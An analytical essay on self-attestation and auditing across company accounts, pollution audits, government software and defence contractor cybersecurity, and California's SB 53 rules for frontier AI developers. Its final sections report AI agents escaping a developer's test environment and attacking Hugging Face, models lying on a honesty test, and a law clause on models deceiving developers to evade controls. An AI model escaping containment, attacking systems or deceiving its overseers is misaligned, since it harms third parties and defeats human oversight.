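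In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) studied the first five months of the rule. They first compared each company's audit with the previous year's. Abnormal accruals and the predicted risk of misstated accounts had both fallen, but fees had risen and auditors seemed to make more mistakes about companies' internal controls.

The researchers then tested whether the rule had caused these changes by comparing the results with two groups of companies that it should have affected less. Some large companies had already introduced their audit partner at the annual shareholders' meeting and put the recording or transcript online. Others had received their audit reports in the seven months before the rule began. Compared with each group, the newly named partners' audits showed no significant change on eight of nine measures of quality, but companies recognised bad news in their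 profits sooner. Fees rose by about 4% relative to companies that had already named their partners, but not relative to the other group. A comparison with British companies also found no significant effect.

The study was large enough for its results to make a big improvement unlikely. In the comparison with companies that had already named their partners, the margin of error for the change in abnormal accruals ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. Carcello and Li's equivalent estimate for Britain, a fall of 0.041, is outside that range.

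A smaller effect is still possible. A partner with several clients may have become more careful with all of them once she knew her name would soon appear for one, which would make the rule look less effective than it was. The study also covers only the first year, before anyone could build a record of how each partner's clients had fared. According to Cunningham and colleagues, participants in one experiment were less willing to invest in a company if its audit partner had another client that had corrected its accounts. However, another study found no significant trading in response to the release of the real names.

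Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, reported better and faster audits, and higher fees, in the first year of the American rule. They compared audits before and after the rule without the comparison groups that Cunningham and colleagues used. Cunningham and colleagues also found improvements, but these disappeared when they added those groups. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore have been a general trend.

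Naming partners may also have made them more defensive. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) found that auditors became more likely to warn that a company might not survive, and that more of these warnings were false alarms. A partner who fears for her reputation has reason to issue such a warning, since people are more likely to blame her for missing a bankruptcy than for predicting one that never happens. But some of the increase may have come from a new accounting standard on these warnings, which took effect at about the same time. Cunningham and colleagues left the warnings out of their study for that reason.

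### Why the British and American results differ

One explanation is that British partners sign the report and American partners don't. An American partner's name appears on a form that she may never see and few investors read, so being named may not make her feel any more responsible. Many investors had wanted a signature for this reason.

Evidence from the Netherlands counts against this explanation. Dutch partners also had to start signing their reports, where this had not been customary. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, compared Dutch audits after the change with earlier Dutch audits and with British ones. According to Cunningham and colleagues, they found no substantial change in quality. If signing were enough to improve audits, it should have helped there too.

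American partners may also have had less room to improve, because they already faced PCAOB inspections and a greater risk of lawsuits than British partners, since Britain did not allow class actions. If so, a signature could still help in countries where auditors face little scrutiny. But the new British criminal offence is at least as good an explanation, because it exposed partners to punishment just as they began to sign. The evidence from the three countries gives little reason to expect much from a partner's name or signature alone.

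Naming a partner leaves the conflict of interest in place, because the client still chooses and pays her firm. A bad audit may do more damage to her career if someone discovers it, but naming her does little to make discovery more likely. The Gujarat reform changed who chose and paid the auditor, and it made discovery much more likely.

Nobody has tested naming and independent checks on the same group of auditors, so we can't conclude from this that the Gujarat reforms can work and naming can't. Many of Gujarat's auditors were inventing data, which left a lot to improve. American company audits are rarely that bad, so the Gujarat reforms might also have shown little effect in the US.

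### From smoke to judgement

Pollution is unusually easy to check. The law sets a numerical limit, and a second person can repeat the measurement at the same chimney a few days later. Emissions vary from day to day, so an honest auditor's reading will sometimes differ from the checker's, but these differences should mostly cancel out over many readings.

Auditing company accounts takes more judgement than testing a water sample. Competent auditors can disagree about how many customers will fail to pay their bills or what a struggling subsidiary is worth. If their pay depended on agreeing with a checker, they might report whatever they expected the checker to conclude. Repeating a large audit would also cost far more than taking another water sample.

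Random assignment is also harder when clients are complicated. An auditor may need a long time to understand a bank's books, and much of that effort is wasted if she moves on after a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. A longer assignment gives her more time to grow close to the client, but the client still can't dismiss her for an unwelcome report. Random assignment also requires enough qualified firms to choose from, which is a problem in a market that a few large firms dominate.

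Central payment is easier to transfer to other kinds of audit, since a regulator can collect a fee from companies and pay the auditors in almost any field. It can also recheck the parts of an audit that have definite answers, such as whether a bank balance matches the bank's own records or whether the auditor carried out a test she reported. Such checks would catch auditors who invent their results, as many did in Gujarat, but not those who do all the work and then make a poor judgement. Rechecking the work of licensed verifiers of AI models would have the same limit wherever their conclusions rest on judgement.

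Even an honest measurement can mislead if the client knows when it will be taken. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so a plant could run its pollution controls during the visit and switch them off afterwards. The checkers arrived unannounced, which makes this harder. Surprise visits are much less practical when an auditor needs weeks of the client's help to understand what she is auditing.

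## Software suppliers attesting to security for the US government

No instrument measures how secure a program is, and a flaw can go unnoticed for years, so an executive who attested that her software was secure would be guessing. The US government therefore asked suppliers to sign statements about how they wrote their software. Some laws now similarly require AI developers to provide information about their safety procedures.

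### What the supplier signed

In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, and federal agencies installed it. After that attack and some smaller ones, the government wanted a standard way to evaluate its suppliers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified*. In May 2021 an executive order required NIST to identify practices that make software more secure. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, told agencies to use a supplier's software only if the supplier had attested to following some of these practices. The rule covered software that suppliers developed, substantially revised or continuously updated after that date. It exempted free software and programs that agencies wrote themselves.

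The form, which the government's main purchasing agency issued as GSA's *Secure Software Development Attestation* (2024), had the signer attest "to the best of my knowledge" that the company consistently:

- built its software in secure environments, with measures such as multi-factor authentication, encryption of sensitive data and monitoring for attacks;
- made "a good-faith effort" to keep its own code and outside components trustworthy;
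- kept records of where the code and components came from, "to the greatest extent feasible";
- checked for vulnerabilities before each release, had a policy for dealing with them, and ran a programme for outsiders to report more.

Some of these statements are easy to prove false. A supplier's claim to enforce multi-factor authentication is false if programmers can reach its build system with only a password. Other statements are so loosely worded that almost any company could sign them. A supplier could also truthfully say it had a vulnerability policy while releasing software with known flaws, if the policy allowed this.

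The standard form required no evidence beyond the signature. The government estimated that completing it would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, enough time to ask a few colleagues but not to inspect how a large company writes software. A supplier could instead attach a report by an approved outside assessor, and then nobody at the company had to sign. A supplier that could not vouch for a practice had an alternative to lying or losing its customer. It could explain how it was reducing the risk and submit a plan to fix the gap, and the agency could ask OMB for permission to keep using the software.

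Early drafts of the attestation form required the signature of the chief executive or chief operating officer. The final version also accepted a designee if that person was an employee with authority to bind the company, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form*. A head of security probably knows more than the chief executive about how the company protects its code, but has less power to pay for improvements.

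### The White House withdraws the mandate

OMB ended the requirement on January 23, 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, OMB director Russell Vought (2026) wrote that the policy had imposed "unproven and burdensome" processes that "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He also wrote that it had diverted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own software and had ignored insecure hardware. Agencies may still ask for the form, and they can also require a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program. Vought stressed that each agency head is ultimately responsible for the security of the software on the agency's network.

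Two former officials defended the form in Cybersecurity Dive. Nicholas Leiserson, who worked on cyber policy in the Biden White House, called it "a stepping stone to more secure software" and said that ending it without a replacement was a step backward. Allan Friedman, formerly of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said it was meant to help agencies that lacked the resources to design their own approach, and to spare suppliers dozens of different requirements. Each agency can now set its own requirements, so suppliers may have to meet many different ones.

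Steve Lipner, executive director of the industry group SAFECode, wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the group also had not found the form especially burdensome. Its main concern was that the form covered only some of NIST's practices. He added that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet NIST's requirements anyway, which suggests that the form changed little at such companies. Any improvement would have had to come from weaker suppliers that adopted new practices so they could sign truthfully, and those suppliers would also have found it the most expensive.

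Vought's contrast between compliance and security investment is fair if these weaker suppliers paid lawyers to decide that their existing practices counted as "a good-faith effort", but not if they introduced multi-factor authentication because their chief executives were afraid to sign without it. In that case, complying was a security investment. Nobody could tell from the signed forms which of these a supplier had done.

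### Defence contractors that graded themselves

The Pentagon is more precise. Since 2016 it has required contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements. Its inspector general found in 2019 that contractors met these requirements inconsistently, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Contractors enter their own scores in a Pentagon database, ranging from −203 for meeting none of the requirements to 110 for meeting all of them.

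LOGZONE, a contractor in Alabama, gave itself the maximum cybersecurity score of 110 in October 2021, but Pentagon assessors gave it −170 in 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026). The lowest possible score is −203. Another contractor, MORSE Corp, reported a score of 104 when an outside audit put it at −142, according to *Your SPRS Score Is a First Impression*, a blog post by the technology vendor DTC.

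Gaps this large are hard to explain as honest disagreements about what a requirement means. But both companies paid settlements over their scores, so they are probably among the worst cases. To find the typical gap, the Pentagon would have to assess a random sample of contractors and compare the results with the scores already in its database.

Contractors have become less sure of their scores. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* reports on a 2026 survey for CyberSheath, a company that helps contractors comply. Average self-reported scores reached a record high, but only 65% of contractors were extremely or very confident that theirs was accurate, down from 89% a year earlier and 94% in 2024. CyberSheath has a commercial interest in contractors' doubts. Still, one would expect confidence to fall if companies had started checking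 more closely because outside assessors were about to visit.

### Paying for a false score without a breach

The government recovers money from contractors like these under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes a false statement to obtain federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth, so a company that signs without checking can still be liable. An honest mistake is not enough for liability. The false statement must also matter to the government's decision to pay. A trade column in Defense and Munitions warns that a misleading score can count as a false statement even if the contractor intended to meet the requirements later.

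Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. This gives a signer's colleagues, who often know whether the statement is true, a reason to report a false one. MORSE paid $4.6 million, of which a whistleblower inside the company received $851,000, or about 18%.

LOGZONE agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144 to settle US government allegations that it had failed to put required security controls in place on two Navy contracts between May 2021 and March 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026). The company did not admit liability. The case began with the Pentagon's assessment rather than a whistleblower, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ's LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations*. Half of the payment was restitution, so LOGZONE paid twice the agreed loss, although the law allows three times. The company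 paid the settlement, rather than whoever had entered the score.

Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026) describes failure to meet a contract's cybersecurity terms as a sufficient basis for potential liability, even without proof that hackers stole anything. This makes the law a better deterrent than one that punishes only companies that suffer a breach. Many insecure companies are never breached, and others never notice the intruder, so a law that required a breach would rarely punish them.

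Even so, settlements alone are probably too rare to make compliance cheaper than reporting a false score. The Small Business Administration estimates that compliance can cost a small firm about $388,600 even if it is allowed to assess itself, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). If such a firm risked only a settlement of $507,144, as LOGZONE paid, compliance would be cheaper only if the chance of being caught were above 77%. LOGZONE's was the first publicly reported cybersecurity settlement of the fiscal year, and it came more than eight months in. If 5,000 contractors had seriously false scores and the government settled with ten of them a year, each would have a 0.2% chance of paying in any one year.

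Legal fees, lost contracts and the risk of being reported by a disgruntled employee also deter contractors from exaggerating their security scores. A contractor could avoid both the penalties for exaggerating and the expense of improving its security by honestly reporting a low score, but it might then lose the contract to a competitor that had exaggerated.

### Outside assessment, planned and suspended

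The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check whether contractors met the requirements, and simplified it in 2024. GAO describes three levels:

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or, if the information is defence-related, an accredited outside firm, every three years |
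| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 134 | The Pentagon's own assessors, every three years |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still meets the requirements. This covers the time between assessments. An official who signs the affirmation soon after an assessor's visit has much better grounds for it than one who relies on the company's own score.

Contractors hire their own outside assessors, so the assessors have some of the same reasons to be lenient as Gujarat's pollution auditors. But they do not seem to pass everyone. MeriTalk reported that in the CyberSheath survey, 63% of contractors that had been through an outside assessment said they passed at the first attempt, although 97% had paid for help to prepare. The other 37% might well have passed if they had assessed themselves.

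Self-assessments under CMMC began to appear in contracts in November 2025, and outside assessments were due to follow a year later. On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments. In *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Defense Department) blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" for driving innovative companies out of defence work. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also said there were too few assessors to meet the November deadline, according to the department's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026). Roughly 100,000 or more contractors would eventually have needed an assessment, according to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*. Four months before the suspension, GAO had warned that the Pentagon had no documented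 plan for a shortage of assessors.

The shortage is a good reason for delay, but the argument about cost is weaker. The Small Business Administration puts the total for a small firm that needs an outside assessment at up to $593,800. Its estimate for a firm that assesses itself is about two-thirds of that, if the two estimates are comparable. The Pentagon's estimates for the assessments alone, announced in 2021, ranged from $4,042 to $117,768. Much of the rest of the Small Business Administration's total presumably pays for the security measures, which contractors handling sensitive information have been required to have since 2016. Some contractors that now find the cost prohibitive may not have been meeting the requirements before.

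More than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the Pentagon's review supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Most came from contractors who would have had to pay for the assessments. Davies also said that CMMC relied too much on assessments at a single point in time. Self-assessment every three years has the same weakness, because a company can let its security slip soon after either kind of assessment.

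Matthew Travis called self-attestation by defence contractors "a failed methodology" in *The Cyber AB's Response to the DoW's Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance*. He runs the body that accredits the assessors, so he has an interest in their work continuing. McLaughlin and Rishikof (2026) questioned in *Rulemaking by Memo* whether the suspension would survive a court challenge.

In September the Pentagon ordered contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from contracts, and by late October its task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Self-assessments and a limited number of government assessments continue. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* notes that enforcement now depends more on whether those self-assessments are accurate.

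### Measuring whether security improved

Vought called the software form unproven in his memo but cited no figures on vulnerabilities or breaches. Leiserson and Friedman defended the form's purpose rather than any measured result. It is therefore still unclear whether attestation made software safer.

Counting reported vulnerabilities could give the wrong answer, because the form required suppliers to run a programme for outsiders to report them. A supplier that started such a programme so it could sign the form would probably have received more reports, even if its software was becoming safer. A better study would have independent testers attack a random sample of products, using the same methods and time for each. It could compare suppliers that had to attest with similar suppliers that did not sell to the government, before and after the rule began. Comparing agencies that keep the form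 with those that drop it would be less useful, since many suppliers sell the same product to both.

Defense contractors' security would be easier to study, because the Pentagon already has their security scores and some must report cyber incidents that affect critical work. In 2021 GAO recommended that the Pentagon measure CMMC by its results, and it has since adopted measures to do so. If the Pentagon phased in outside assessments in random order, as the Norwegian trial did with the surgical checklist, researchers could measure the effect on breaches. They would need to search for intrusions themselves, because a company with poor security is also less likely to notice one.

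The Pentagon could begin with the assessments it still carries out, by choosing some of the companies to assess at random and publishing how far their own scores were from the assessors'. This would show how reliable self-reported scores are. Every contractor would also know that an assessor might check its score, even if nobody had complained.

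## What frontier AI developers now state in law, and how it has held up

Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework sets out how the developer assesses severe risks from its models and what it will do at each level of risk. A developer that breaks its own framework now breaks the law, but it chooses most of the framework's rules itself. Defence contractors, by contrast, assess their own security against requirements set by the government.

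### The certificate that California dropped

California first considered a requirement much closer to the certifications that chief executives sign. An April 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) would have made developers of very large models send a new state agency an annual certification of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The draft expressly attached perjury only to a different certificate, which would have exempted a developer from many of the bill's duties if it claimed that it could rule out dangerous capabilities.

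By June, the California Legislature had put the annual certification under penalty of perjury too. The developer also had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities and the risk that its own safety rules would not be enough to prevent harm.

Opponents attacked the perjury clause. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, called it "a surefire way to force developers to flee California". The startup investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail, which Brookings listed among misrepresentations of the bill. Perjury requires a deliberate falsehood, so the clause would not have covered an honest mistake about a model's safety. It would also have done little about an officer who signed without checking. The criminal certification for company accounts has the same weakness.

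In August the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, removed the perjury clause. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary from one of the bill's supporters, the certifications became "statements of compliance", and developers had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance". Developers would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it. A false statement that caused neither would therefore have brought no civil penalty under the bill, although existing law on giving false documents to public agencies still applied.

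In other ways the final version was tougher. It required the statement to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials she had reviewed, the tests behind the statement and any outsiders she had relied on. Stephan could hardly have completed such a form at GMAC without lying about his own conduct or admitting that he didn't check the files. From 2026, each developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year, and the lead auditor would have signed the report. The developer would have chosen and paid the auditor, as plants did in Gujarat, but the auditor would have faced fines for knowingly misrepresenting the findings.

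Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a group of experts, whose recommendations led to SB 53. The table compares the versions.

| Version | What the developer provides | Who signs | Consequence of a false statement | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 | Annual certification | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | Perjury expressly covers only the separate claim that a model is not dangerous | "As appropriate" |
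| SB 1047, June 2024 | Annual certification | Same | Perjury, if deliberate | "As appropriate" |
| SB 1047, as passed | Annual statement of compliance | Same | Existing law on false documents | Every year |
| SB 53, 2025 | Published framework and a report on each new model | Nobody in particular | Up to $1 million per violation, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith | Not required |

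### What SB 53 requires

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model using over 10^26 calculations. Each must publish a framework covering ten subjects, such as how it identifies dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. The developer must describe its approach to each subject, but the law doesn't prescribe one. If the developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

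With each new model, the developer must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outsiders were involved. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The developer must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

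SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage it, and whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. This protects less than "to the best of my knowledge" does. An executive who never asked whether the tests had taken place might sincerely believe they had, but she would struggle to show that her belief was reasonable. The exemption covers only statements. Failing to follow the framework is a separate violation, and the law's text provides no good-faith defence for it.

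No officer has to sign anything, so executives lack the personal reason to ask questions that SB 1047 would have given them. Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, and the limit of $1 million per violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company the law fully covers. Under SB 1047, the limit for a model that cost $100 million in computing power would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

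According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators made the bill less strict in response to opponents. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exemption and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

But SB 53 deters false statements better than the final SB 1047 would have in one respect, because the Attorney General can seek a penalty even if nobody is harmed. Similarly, the US government can recover money from a contractor that reported a false security score before any hacker exploits the weakness. SB 53 also protects employees who assess severe risks if they report violations, but unlike the False Claims Act, it does not offer them a share of the penalty.

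### New York, Europe and Illinois

Several governments have settled on similar requirements. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. It places an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. California has no equivalent office; its emergency-services office receives reports and its Attorney General brings cases. New York's office could notice a missing assessment without waiting for a watchdog to complain, if it has enough staff who understand the models.

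Developers can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company joins by signing the code, but its signature is closer to a pledge about future conduct than to a statement that a particular model is safe. The company then reports on its models to the European Commission's AI Office, which can check the reports and ask for more.

The code also requires a developer to argue that the risk remaining after its safeguards is acceptable, although the developer has considerable freedom to decide what acceptable means. In a comparison of the code with companies' frameworks, the Future of Life Institute (2025) quotes the code's commitment to put safeguards in place "to ensure systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". SB 53, by contrast, would allow a developer to describe weak safeguards accurately and follow them.

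OpenAI uses one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), for both the EU code and California law. The framework makes OpenAI's Irish company responsible for following the EU code, overseen by that company's board. In the US, it makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible and names no individual. OpenAI promises that if it finds it has not followed the EU code, it will draw up a plan to fix the problem. The framework contains no matching promise for California.

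SB 3444, a 2026 Illinois bill that did not become law, would have shielded developers who published safety documents from some claims over harm caused by their models. In the care model, such a shield lowers D, the penalty for an error, once a developer has published the required document. If the developer can write that document cheaply without improving its safeguards, it has less reason to spend money on safeguards than before. The bill would have moved some of the cost of an accident from the developer to the victims.

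SB 53, by contrast, adds to developers' duties under other laws, so publishing a framework gives a developer no immunity if its model hurts someone.

### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's older safety policy. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that this category required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

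OpenAI denied breaking the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if the high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods. It said that its tests and internal experts had found no such ability, but also that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and was relying on substitute tests while it developed better ones.

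Some outsiders rejected that reading. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that two other AI safety commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion. Her article presents the Midas Project's own findings, so it is not an independent judgement of them.

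Even if OpenAI's reading was the intended one, the company could have clarified its framework before it needed the exception. A clarification released with the model looks much like a rule change. SB 53 would require OpenAI to publish the new version with a justification if it changed the rule, but not if it only explained it. The Attorney General would have to persuade a judge that the old wording was clear, which the judge might well find harder to decide than whether a company's accounts were wrong.

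Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. A similar rule for safety frameworks would give developers a reason to write them clearly, but SB 53 doesn't contain one. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, and would not confirm or deny an investigation.

Google's framework led to a similar dispute the same month. Google had committed to new evaluations, or structured tests of a model's abilities, whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities". On February 12, it released a version of Deep Think that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later said further evaluations had confirmed the update was safe. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its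 own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on this new model. If so, Google pointed the public to tests of a different model, but the inference rests mainly on timing and test scores.

### The missing risk tiers

By September the Midas Project had a new complaint, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times by releasing the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing the risk tiers described in the Frontier Governance Framework. The framework numbers these tiers from one to three and describes four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

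*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the documents OpenAI published with these models contained no tiers and no sections for the four kinds of risk. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework and put Astra in the highest category for cyber risk. The Midas Project said that the Preparedness Framework included no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53, and that the newer document explained how its existing practices met the law's requirements.

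The Frontier Governance Framework is less definite about tiers than the allegation suggests. OpenAI says it will use tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and sets out no tiers for it. Most of the loss-of-control tiers are also exploratory and "may evolve substantially". OpenAI says it reviews the tiers for each kind of risk when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, but it never plainly promises to publish a number for each one.

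The Midas Project may have a stronger argument under SB 53. The law requires a developer to publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, and their results, whatever the developer promised there about tiers. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, the public should be able to find a summary. If it did not, it may have failed to follow its framework, which lists loss of control among the risks OpenAI assesses before release. OpenAI could reply that tests described elsewhere in its reports covered the same ground, so someone would need to compare the reports with the framework line by line.

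This kind of dispute is still easier to resolve than the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can check whether a published report includes a summary, just as anyone can check a research paper against a journal's checklist. But a penalty would probably matter little to OpenAI. If each of the three releases counted as one violation, it would pay at most $3 million.

### California sues over OpenAI's assurances

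On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its safety practices. The case arose from a July incident in which AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days.

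The state alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI violated its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but has refused to give the state detailed information about all the incidents. No court has ruled on these claims.

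The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, including misleading the public. The other law it cites lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers a whole community. The state argues that people who use internet-connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments. Neither the title page nor the opening summary mentions SB 53, but it could still matter because a breach of another law can count as an unlawful business practice.

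The older laws are more useful to the state because SB 53 provides only for civil penalties, and California is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct. An order to stop certain tests until OpenAI can contain them would probably cost the company far more than $1 million, and would do more to prevent another escape.

SB 53 also fits the July attack poorly. Its duty to report a loss of control applies only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A developer must report other incidents if they cause catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives the developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. According to the committee's analysis, legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that caused harm. An attack by hundreds of agents on another company may therefore have fallen outside the reporting duty, unless the agents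 deceived OpenAI in that way.

OpenAI's formal answer was not yet due in early December, since defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint. It had already called publicly for stronger rules, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that it wanted SB 53 to go beyond reporting. In a later policy statement, OpenAI listed new precautions, including stronger isolation for its research systems and wider monitoring of models during tests. It also said that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as intended, before most employees could use it. These measures could reduce the risk of another attack, but they do not show whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were true.

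If California wins, it will have held a developer to public statements that nobody signed and no AI law required. Statements on a company's blog would then carry legal risk too, and a cautious company might publish fewer of them.

### The incentive to promise less

SB 53 punishes developers for breaking their promises but sets almost no minimum for what they must promise. One developer might commit to a specific test before every release, while another commits to testing "where appropriate". If both skip the test once, only the first has clearly broken the law. A lawyer reviewing a draft framework therefore has good reason to replace "will" with "may". OpenAI's framework puts its legal department in charge of updates.

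Some of the framework's wording fits this incentive. OpenAI says it "may" seek outside experts' views, and that it uses a "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a danger threshold. Such wording can also be honest, because nobody has a reliable test for loss of control, and a precise promise about something a company can't measure would be misleading.

When Anthropic, the maker of Claude, endorsed SB 53, it pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the law would formalise. But shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the legal requirements and said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them.

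Anthropic said its voluntary policy reflected what it thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. This is a reasonable argument for having two documents, because companies might stop making ambitious commitments if every one became legally binding. But it also leaves their most ambitious commitments without direct legal enforcement. OpenAI similarly separates its Frontier Governance Framework from its Preparedness Framework.

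In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its voluntary policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). According to Gallagher, the new version dropped the central commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. Two months earlier, Anthropic had said that SB 53 ensured developers could not abandon their commitments "quietly". It announced this change openly but still removed the commitment.

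SB 53 probably did not cause that change. Anthropic had already moved its legal obligations into another document, so weakening the voluntary policy did little to reduce its legal risk. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, blamed competitors who were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

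Karnofsky's account points to a problem with any strict promise that depends on the company's own tests. If a finding of danger would stop a product worth billions, the people who interpret the tests have a strong reason to find the product safe. Gujarat's auditors had the same kind of incentive, with a few hundred dollars at stake. A weaker promise can lead people to interpret the tests more honestly, because less depends on the result.

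In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI policy research centre GovAI preferred honesty about a company's limits to commitments it would not keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if its competitors did not make similar ones.

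Anthropic has since revised the policy several more times, reaching *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in July. Frequent revision is not new, as Anthropic had issued four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, before the law. It may also be sensible when models improve so quickly. The number of revisions alone doesn't show whether the promises became weaker.

Companies also had trouble keeping precise promises before the law applied. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model with a score of 71.9% and argued that the rule did not apply to coding models. A later model scored 49%, just under the limit. One narrow pass could easily be chance, but it is also what we should expect if a company trains a model until it meets the threshold.

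The xAI case shows why a developer might prefer vague wording even when it faces no fine. Anyone could compare 71.9% with 50%, so xAI had to defend its decision in public, whereas OpenAI's critics had to argue about what "in conjunction with" meant.

### Whether the law has changed what developers do

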